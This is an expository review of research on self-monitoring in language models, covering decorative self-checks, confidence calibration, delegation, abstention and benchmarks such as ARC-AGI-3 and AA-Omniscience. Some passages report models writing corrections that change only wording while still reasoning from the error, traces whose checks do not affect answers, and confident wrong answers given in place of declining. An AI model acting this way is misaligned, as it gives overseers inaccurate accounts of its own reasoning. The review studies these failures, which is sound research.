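A trace can contain the language of checking, such as "Wait, let me check," but an actual check must be able to affect the answer. Suppose the pencil trace contains 8 × 15 = 130 and later continues, "Wait, 8 × 15 is 120, so 24 pencils are left." If the model still answers 14, the correction in the trace had no effect on the answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, test for such effects by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the model's probability of giving its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is

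½ × (size of the change with earlier steps intact + size of the change with earlier steps altered).

A step is called "decorative" if it has almost no effect. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's scored 0.005 or less. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps reduced one model's accuracy only slightly.

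A check may be useful even if its score is low. If the earlier steps are correct, a check that confirms them leaves the answer unchanged, though it might have caught an error if there had been one. Altering the earlier steps partly tests for this, but it changes all of them at once, so the result differs from a trace with a single error.

A model can also appear to correct an error while continuing to rely on it. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error. During its first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same mistake. During later solutions, these fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals rose to 31.1%, leaving real corrections below 5%.

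More specific instructions can make reflection much more effective. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut each trace off after that answer. They then gave the model instructions and examples for identifying the cause of a failure, considering alternatives and changing its approach. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers. The researchers had selected only wrong answers, however, so the experiment did not test whether the models could distinguish them from correct ones.

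## What reasoning traces show about monitoring and change of strategy

Reasoning traces offer evidence of whether models check a step, question their method or try another without being asked. Li and colleagues labelled 192,212 traces for the November 2026 version of their study. Their taxonomy separates verification from evaluation of one's reasoning. They also compared people and models on the same 30 problems.

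### Scoring a trace

Most of the collection, 169,552 traces, comes from 16 open models that each solved 10,597 text problems. Another 4,660 traces come from a model answering questions about sound recordings. The remaining 18,000 are curated worked examples for image problems, so they don't show how a model reasons on its own.

For the comparison with people, Li and colleagues wrote ten problems of each of three types. Story problems, like the pencil problem, are well-structured, with a clear goal and a known way to reach it. Diagnosis-solution problems are less well-structured. In one, a friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to work out what is going on and what to do about it. Case analyses are ill-structured, with unclear goals, several solution paths and no simple way to check the answer.

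Volunteers recruited through the platform Prolific thought aloud while they worked, and 236 of them produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Fifteen of the text models solved each problem once, which gave 450 traces.

GPT-4.1 scored every element in every trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). The score depends on how clearly an element appears, so a trace with one clear check can get the same 2 as a trace with twenty.

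Longer traces contain more elements, and the median model trace has 475 words, compared with 326 for people. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each score for length:

adjusted score = score × ln(368) / ln(number of words),

where 368 is the overall median length. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a 475-word trace and 2.04 in a 326-word one, so the correction is small. After it, 25 of the 28 elements still appear more in model traces than in human ones.

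GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, by majority of five votes. It compared each answer with a reference, either the known answer or, if there was none, a response from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An answer counted as correct if it was at least as good as the reference. Of the human answers, 38% were correct. The averages Li and colleagues report imply that about 80% of the models' answers were correct, which leaves only about 90 wrong model traces to study.

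### People and models on ill-structured problems

The table gives differences in the adjusted score. The first two numeric columns show the change from story problems to case analysis, and the last two show the average for correct traces minus the average for wrong ones.

| Element | Story to case, people | Story to case, models | Correct minus wrong, people | Correct minus wrong, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
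| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Evaluation of one's reasoning | −0.08 | −0.72 | +0.13 | +0.60 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Decomposition | −0.08 | −0.34 | +0.45 | +0.49 |
| Logical coherence | −0.37 | −0.23 | +0.79 | +0.17 |

The models checked steps and judged their progress much less on case analysis than on story problems, while people did so only slightly less. People also considered their goals and the limits of their knowledge a little more on case analysis, while the models did so less.

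Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, whereas models monitor themselves more when an answer is easy to check. They suggest that this pattern in models comes from training on problems with checkable answers. Some of the decline is reasonable, since a story problem contains arithmetic that a solver can redo and a case analysis usually doesn't. The decline in evaluation is more worrying, because a solver has more reason to ask whether the approach is working when the problem is open-ended.

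The difference in verification is probably smaller than it looks. Human traces averaged only 0.41 for verification across the three problem types, and a score can't go below zero, so people's scores had little room to fall by 0.76.

People who think aloud also leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Rechecking a sum is such a step, and story problems contain the most sums. If people checked their arithmetic silently, the transcripts understate how much they verified on story problems, and so also understate how much less they verified on case analysis. Neither point explains the difference in evaluation as easily.

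### Correct and wrong traces

Forward chaining and decomposition were among the best predictors of success in both models and people. In models, evaluation had the largest gap between correct and wrong traces, followed closely by verification. Both gaps were much smaller in people.

Li and colleagues also calculated each element's share of a trace's total score. Verification made up about 2.9% of the total in models' correct traces and 0.8% in their wrong ones. Evaluation made up about 3.9% and 2.2%, respectively.

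People showed a different pattern. When they failed, self-awareness made up a larger share of their traces, by 4.5 percentage points, and some remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem. The share was larger mainly because wrong traces contained less of most other elements. The adjusted score for self-awareness was nearly the same in correct traces (0.82) as in wrong ones (0.88).

Incoherent reasoning was a much better sign of failure in people than in models. People who go wrong often sound confused, but a model's trace usually reads well even when it is wrong, so looking for muddled reasoning is an unreliable way to catch a model's mistakes.

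These differences don't establish that checking causes success. The comparison of correct and wrong traces pools all three types of problem, and in the larger collection, models got 72% of story problems right but only 56% of case analyses. If case analyses are harder and less suited to checking, wrong traces will contain less checking even if checking has no effect on success. The detailed results fit this explanation quite well, since the ten elements that models increased most on case analysis all took up a larger share of wrong traces than of correct ones.

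In the larger collection, Li and colleagues measured the association between each element and success separately for each type of problem. Averaged over all 28 elements, the association was 2.4 times as strong on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones. Measuring each type separately controls for differences between types, but problems of the same type still vary in difficulty, and strong models may write more checks than weak ones without the checks being the reason they succeed.

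### Labelling traces with Bloom's taxonomy

A different way of labelling traces gives a partial check on these results. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) used a scheme from education that divides thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. They had seven reasoning models solve 3,138 mathematics problems. A Llama model then split each trace into segments and gave each a single label, whereas Li and colleagues' elements can overlap.

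Two people labelled 1,633 segments to test the method. Their agreement with Llama, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 and 0.91, and their agreement with each other was 0.89. These figures are high, but they cover only the choice of label, not how the text was divided into segments.

Segments labelled "evaluating" were rare at the start of a trace and usually became more common towards the end, where they made up about half of all segments in two Qwen3 models. Kang and colleagues found that reflection after the first answer rarely changes it, which suggests that much of this late checking has little effect. Bloom's "evaluating" covers both checking a result and criticising an approach, so the labels can't separate verification from evaluation of one's reasoning.

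The amount of checking in a trace is a poor guide to how well a model solves problems. Evaluating made up 21.0% of trace segments for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and 18.6% for DeepSeek-R1. On Li and colleagues' text problems, the small model got 36% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 84%.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also tried to predict from the labels whether an answer was correct, using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Trace length alone gave an AUROC of 0.613, with longer traces more often wrong. Adding the share of each level and the transitions between levels raised this to 0.676, but the proportion of correct predictions rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%.

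Moving from applying to evaluating was the strongest sign of a correct answer. Moving back and forth between analysing and evaluating was a sign of a wrong answer, but hard problems could cause both. These results therefore have the same weakness as the comparison of correct and wrong traces above.

Someone who reads only the final response also misses much of the checking. Evaluating made up 18.8% of segments in the traces but 5.4% of those in the solutions the models then presented.

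### Whether a trace reflects the reasoning

Labelling a reasoning trace can show what a model wrote, but the model may have reached its answer some other way. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found self-checks that barely affected the answer, while Phan and colleagues found traces that ended in a wrong answer but were followed by a right one. A low verification score is therefore good evidence that a model writes few checks, but weaker evidence that it does little checking.

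Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people who think aloud, and dealt with it by comparing what people said with an independent record of what they did. Li and colleagues propose something similar for models. A researcher could change the outcome of a check in the trace and see whether the answer changes, then do the same for other elements. The results would show which kinds of step are worth monitoring.

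The scoring could also favour one group. Li and colleagues developed GPT-4.1's instructions using pilot transcripts from 18 people, which two annotators had scored by hand, but GPT-4.1 might still detect a stock phrase such as "let me double-check" more reliably than the same thought in rambling speech. All the text models are open models from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

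### Turning successful traces into instructions

Experiments that change how a model reasons give better evidence of cause. Li and colleagues identified the sequence of elements most associated with success on each type of problem. On both algorithmic and diagnosis-solution problems, that sequence began with selective attention, which means picking out the relevant details. Models more often began with forward chaining, so they tended to start solving before working out which details mattered. Forward chaining came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis-solution problems.

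Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each successful sequence into written instructions, which ranged from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas, where no solution satisfies everyone. Li and colleagues put these instructions before the problem and tested 15 models on 11 types of problem. For each model and problem type, they used 50 problems, aiming for half that the model had originally got right and half wrong, so they could see whether the instructions hurt as well as helped.

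The figures below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Each group contains five models, sorted by their accuracy without guidance.

| Group | All 11 types | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| Middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| All models | +0.9 | +2.6 | +4.4 |

The paper's text gives the average gain on well-structured problems as 1.6 points, but its table gives 2.6. The table's figure matches the results for the three problem types in the average, so 1.6 is probably a mistake.

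The strongest group's gain on ill-structured problems came mostly from dilemmas, which improved by 18.8 points, compared with 8.4 for case analysis and 2.0 for design. The two smallest models lost 13.1 and 9.5 points over all problem types. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan with several phases is itself demanding, and that weak models can't do it while also solving the problem.

The results are decent evidence that strong models can reason better than they do by default, but weaker evidence about why. The experiment compared the instructions with no instructions, so it can't show whether the particular sequence mattered or whether any long, sensible advice would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers for problems without a checkable answer, so guided answers may have scored higher partly because they resembled Claude's. This would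 affect dilemmas more than arithmetic.

The instructions prescribed a whole way of working, so the experiment didn't test monitoring on its own either. The researchers had also matched the instructions to the type of problem, so the model didn't have to choose its method.

### When changing method helps

Adaptation means changing method when evidence shows that the current one is failing. It requires monitoring, to notice the failure, and control, to act on it. Liu and colleagues cite a stricter definition by Fleig-Goldstein, who calls the ability "meta-reflection". Under this definition, the task must change so that the model would perform worse if it carried on as before, and the change of strategy must be visible in what the model does, so merely announcing a new approach in the trace would not be enough.

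A model that switches strategies often isn't necessarily adapting well. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) describes a solver that, after a failed attempt, keeps its approach with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another at random. Switching helps when a failure is evidence that the current approach is worse than the alternatives.

Suppose that method A works 60% of the time and method B 20%, and that a second attempt with the same method has the same chance as the first. The solver can't tell which method is better, but it happens to choose A 60% of the time. If an attempt fails, the probability that the solver was using A is

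(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 43%.

Repeating the same method would then succeed 37% of the time, and switching would succeed 43% of the time. If the solver chose A 80% of the time, most failed attempts would still have used A, and switching would lower the chance of success from 47% to 33%. Repeating and switching have the same chance of success when the solver chooses A two-thirds of the time.

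How often a model writes "let me try another approach" is therefore a poor measure of how well it adapts. This is consistent with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that spontaneous changes of strategy seldom helped.

### Benchmarks with hidden rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of simple visual games with no stated rules or goal. An agent has to find out what its actions do and how to win, then use that knowledge to finish each level. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so an agent that keeps repeating a useless move scores lower even if it eventually wins.

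Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With another harness, the same model scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

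From one request to the next, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "high", GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the model could keep its reasoning, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may also lose its record of what has already failed, so a model that scores low with the standard harness may still be able to adapt.

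Zeng and colleagues raised scores with a harness that requires the model to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and revise it when a prediction fails. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games with it. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used Fable to rerun any game on which Opus scored below 80 and kept the better result.

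*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the harness that preserves reasoning. In a separate competition, whose winning systems can run offline, the winner scored 72.56%.

These scores are strong evidence that the best agents can learn unfamiliar rules efficiently. They are weaker evidence about whether agents can give up a mistaken belief, because an agent that guesses the rules correctly at once needs fewer actions than one that has to discard a wrong guess.

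### Benchmarks whose rules change

A task whose rules change partway through tests adaptation more directly. Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for this purpose. People work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and then the rule changes without warning.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test for language-model agents. The agent learns that objects A and B together activate a detector and confirms this several times, but then the same pair fails to activate it. The agent has to realise that the rule has changed and learn from scratch which objects matter and how they combine.

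*EvoBelief* (2026) uses a small simulated world in which an agent must find the key that opens a door. A red key that matches the door is a decoy. Each run has 40 episodes, and the working key changes without warning after the 20th. The EvoBelief agent keeps explicit rules about the world, drops a rule when evidence contradicts it, and starts experimenting again. It solved most episodes both before and after the change.

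Two other systems rarely succeeded on the versions that required discovering a hidden rule. These failures are evidence of trouble discovering a rule more than trouble replacing one, since an agent that never learned the first rule has no rule to replace. When the researchers stopped EvoBelief from running its own experiments, it succeeded no more often than its starting assumptions allowed.

A test can also measure whether an agent notices a change separately from whether it adapts. In one task from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the agent explores an environment, then enters a version with one rule changed. It has to report the change as soon as it detects it and identify the exact frame in which the change occurred. The task penalizes reporting too early, so an agent can't do well by reporting a change immediately.

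A model may notice something relevant and still not act on it. In an example from *LatentGym* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played ten rounds of a game of guessing a whole number between 365 and 10,365. After each guess, it learned whether the target was higher or lower. Unknown to the model, every target lay between 1,400 and 2,400. Repeatedly halving the full range takes at most 14 guesses to find the target, compared with at most 10 for the narrower range.

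By the tenth round, the model's trace included the observation that all nine earlier targets fell between 1,461 and 2,278, far below the upper limit, but the model did not use this to narrow its search. A scorer who looked only for signs of monitoring in the trace would have given it credit. Telling models about the pattern didn't reliably solve the problem. Sometimes they did worse than with a vaguer description, because they also had to determine how much to rely on the information.

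## Knowing whether an answer is right, and acting on it

A model can detect something useful and fail to act on it, as Gemini did in the number-guessing game. It can also fail to act on low confidence in an answer. Researchers therefore test how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right, and what the model does when an answer is probably wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

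If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, is AUROC, which Zhou and colleagues used for predictions of success on test items. For a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one,

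AUROC = P(confidence is higher on the right answer) + ½ × P(confidence is the same on both).

As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose models X and Y each get 70% of their answers right. X gives every answer a confidence of 70%, while Y gives 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
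| Average confidence | 70% | 87% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error | 0.21 | 0.199 |

X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Y's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, though it is too high by 17 percentage points on average. Y's fault is much easier to fix. Anyone with a record of its past answers could see that it was right whenever it gave 90% and wrong whenever it gave 80%, and could relabel the two levels. Relabelling can't separate X's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence level.

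The squared-error penalty from the pencil example combines calibration and discrimination. Averaged over many answers, it splits into three parts:

average squared error = calibration error − resolution + a × (1 − a),

where a is the share of answers that are right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. The three parts are 0, 0 and 0.21 for X, and 0.199, 0.21 and 0.21 for Y. The totals are almost equal, even though the models have opposite strengths.

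AUROC can also mislead when models differ in ability. Signal detection theory, which analyses decisions based on noisy evidence, offers a correction. For a solver that labels statements true or false, it measures ability as

d′ = z(share of true statements called true) − z(share of false statements called true),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A solver that calls 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones true has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. A solver with a high d′ has stronger evidence to work with, so its confidence will tend to separate right from wrong better even if it judges that evidence no more skilfully.

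Meta-d′ measures how well a solver's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own evidence would need for its confidence to separate them equally well. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the solver's actual d′. If the solver above has a meta-d′ of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5, so its confidence leaves out much of the information behind its answers. Liu and colleagues explain that this approach aims to separate self-monitoring from both ability and a general tendency to be confident.

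### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery measures discrimination mainly through choices. Its 524 items cover six areas: learning made-up words, judging factual claims, social understanding, attention, executive functions (for instance, telling whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger) and deciding whether to seek help. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did each item once. In the first five areas, the main measure is

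withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points. A model that keeps all of its answers, or withdraws all of them, has a delta of zero.

Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, even though it got every item right in four of the areas. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, each by an average of at least 15 points. The ranks below leave out DeepSeek-R1.

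| Model | Accuracy rank | Monitoring rank | Average withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | +14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | +31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | +5.1 |

Cacioli's results suggest that a model's accuracy does little to predict how well it monitors itself. The abstract calls the two rankings "largely inverted", but that would produce a strongly negative correlation, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and withdraw delta.

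The monitoring ranks are also uncertain, because accurate models make few mistakes to withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on executive functions, but it got only two of the 88 items wrong (97.7% accuracy). If it had kept one of those two answers, its delta there would have been 43 points. Assuming the five areas count equally, that change would have moved it from first place to fourth.

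Cacioli says that when a model keeps every answer, its behavior is consistent with monitoring without control. That behavior is equally consistent with no monitoring, since the model would make the same choices in either case.

In the help-seeking task, Sonnet answered 98.6% of items directly instead of asking for a hint or declining. Cacioli takes this as a sign that Sonnet monitors its answers but doesn't regulate its approach in advance. However, a hint can earn at most half credit, so answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the right decision. Haiku, which Cacioli praises for both monitoring and regulating, asked for a hint on 13.9% of items and earned 80% of the credit.

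### Whether confidence describes the model or the question

A model's confidence can be good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones without containing any information specific to that model. For example, a model that has learned that questions about obscure treaties are hard can state low confidence on them. This will usually be justified, but it would also be justified for almost any other model.

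Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for this by comparing models with one another. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no when asked if they could solve each item on six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. On questions from the reading test SQuAD, shown without the passages that contain the answers, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in confidence.

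Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If their confidence reflects their own abilities, Claude should do better on that question. Moran and Whiting measured this relationship with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. Averaged over pairs of models, tau was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on the Olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. On SQuAD, even this small correlation disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

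The effect was larger, at 0.072, on a set of competition mathematics problems, and it persisted among models of similar accuracy. It came mostly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how that had gone. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. Trying the problem first is still a good method for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust, although the model has to do all the work of solving it.

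They also asked representative models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" responses as a finer measure. In six of seven comparisons, the average opinion of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own responses did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for Haiku's own responses. Averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the group average could predict better even if each model had some knowledge of itself. The comparison of pairs is stronger evidence, but its yes-or-no answers hide the difference between 55% and 99% confidence, so it could miss small amounts of self-knowledge.

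Some of the missing information may be in the text that models write while judging their confidence. A simple statistical classifier used features of that text, such as hedging and self-correction, and features of the question. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, it predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for GPT-4o's own responses. The classifier had some advantage because it learned from examples of right and wrong answers.

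### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training might give models the self-knowledge they lack by default. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy here means the probability that a model assigns to the correct option.

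On topics held out for testing, the correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the improvement may come from a change in method, since the earlier estimates were numbers the model wrote and the later ones came from a probe that reads the model's internal activations.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was tracking. It might follow accuracy itself, or it might follow output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

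consistency = 1 − H / ln(M),

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose that a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

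When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was stronger (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from different specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency. Across all the data, confidence tracked consistency more and accuracy less as questions became less similar to the training material.

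Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. The model's own state shows how settled an answer is, for any question. But the model has to learn its success rate in a subject from its record, as an outside observer would, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to unfamiliar subjects. The signal that generalises therefore misses the most dangerous errors, those a model would make every time.

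The study covers only small models answering without written reasoning. It also doesn't fully answer Moran and Whiting's question, because different models may give consistent answers to the same questions. A direct test would check whether a model's trained confidence follows its own consistency more closely than it follows another model's consistency.

### Asking about effort and ability

The word "confidence" may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, science and social understanding. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other qualities from 1 to 10. Three of the six concerned competence (effort, understanding and ability). The other three, including pleasantness, concerned feelings or goals and predicted little.

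Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence. On standard tasks, using the best rating for each model raised AUROC over confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, can never do worse than confidence. After the researchers converted the ratings into estimates of success, effort also had the lowest average calibration error. Effort worked best for tasks that needed extended reasoning, while confidence and ability were better for recalling facts.

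Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer some evidence that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task, though they don't claim that the ratings come from introspection. Larger models reported less effort for the same work, and reported effort still predicted failure after accounting for outside ratings of difficulty. Neither result shows that a model can identify its own weak points. Effort would also fall with size if all models ranked questions by the same sense of difficulty and larger ones gave lower numbers throughout. That would match the shared ranking and differing thresholds that Moran and Whiting found.

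Together, these studies suggest that a model's confidence reflects how difficult the question appears and how settled its answer is. There is much less evidence that confidence reflects where the model is stronger or weaker than others of similar ability. A developer choosing which of several models should handle a question would probably learn more from the models' past results than from asking each how confident it is.

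### Delegating a question or changing an answer

A different approach is to give a model a reason to use its confidence and observe what it does. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a difficult trial. Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions. It can then answer each new question itself or let the teammate answer. The aim is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. Suppose the model and its teammate each get half the questions right, independently. Delegating at random would leave the team at 50%. If the model delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong, the teammate would answer half of them correctly, and the team would reach 75%.

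Ackerman tested whether models were more likely to delegate questions they had earlier got wrong, after accounting for surface signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many were, but the relationship was weak. The highest partial correlation, which adjusts for those signs, was 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of whether its answer had been right. Newer models generally did better.

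These results are evidence of a signal beyond superficial difficulty, but they don't contradict Moran and Whiting. Ackerman's controls included human ratings of difficulty and, for some models, estimates of how many educated people would know the answer. Some questions are easy for people but hard for most language models, and a model could delegate those questions because of features they share.

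Models also misread the surface signs. Nearly 30% of those that significantly predicted delegation pointed the wrong way. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. Some models were reluctant to delegate at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

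The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It isn't shown that answer, so to choose a different one, it has to work out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change answers for no particular reason, so Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the earlier response had supposedly been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its rate rises by 30 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.375. The best models scored only about half the maximum.

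On both sets of questions, three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) changed their answers in ways that random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain. They were not the best at delegating, so judging whether an answer is right and predicting what the answer will be seem to be separate skills. All the models Ackerman could check also changed answers more often when they had been uncertain, whereas a model that could reliably predict its earlier answer should change it most often when it had been certain. Telling a model that its answer was wrong may therefore work partly by prompting it to change answers it already doubted, as asking it to review an answer might.

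### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer even when it has no teammate to delegate to. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with missing information, false premises, outdated facts or no known answer. The pencil problem would be a question with missing information if it left out the number of classes. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science.

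Part of the failure occurs after the model has detected that a question can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. In the terms used earlier, this is monitoring without adequate control. But noticing that a question lacks a necessary number is a judgement about the question, and a model needs to monitor itself more when the question is sound and the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

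Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested that more directly on hard tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32.2%, rising to 39.4% when it was prompted to consider the effort required first. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% when forced to answer to 53.2% at best. Its ratings before answering did help predict success, so it apparently had useful information that it didn't use when deciding whether to answer. Gemini 3 Flash was also among the models that kept nearly every answer in Cacioli's battery. Together, the two results are stronger evidence of monitoring without control than the battery alone.

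*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering partially. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, is therefore

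net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy),

with accuracy in percent and the hallucination rate as a fraction. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which gives net scores of about 0 and −10. Only three models scored above zero.

Scores have since risen greatly. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. This means its lead is due more to knowledge than to declining when it lacks an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so not all Gemini models share the earlier ones' tendency to keep every answer.

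A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining too many questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a program that declined everything would have a rate of zero. To tell good judgement from general caution, a test also has to measure how many right answers a model withholds, which it can't do if it records only "I don't know". Cacioli's design measures this by making the model answer before it decides whether to withdraw the answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare the model's choices to answer or decline with its results when it is forced to answer.

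### What a wrong answer costs

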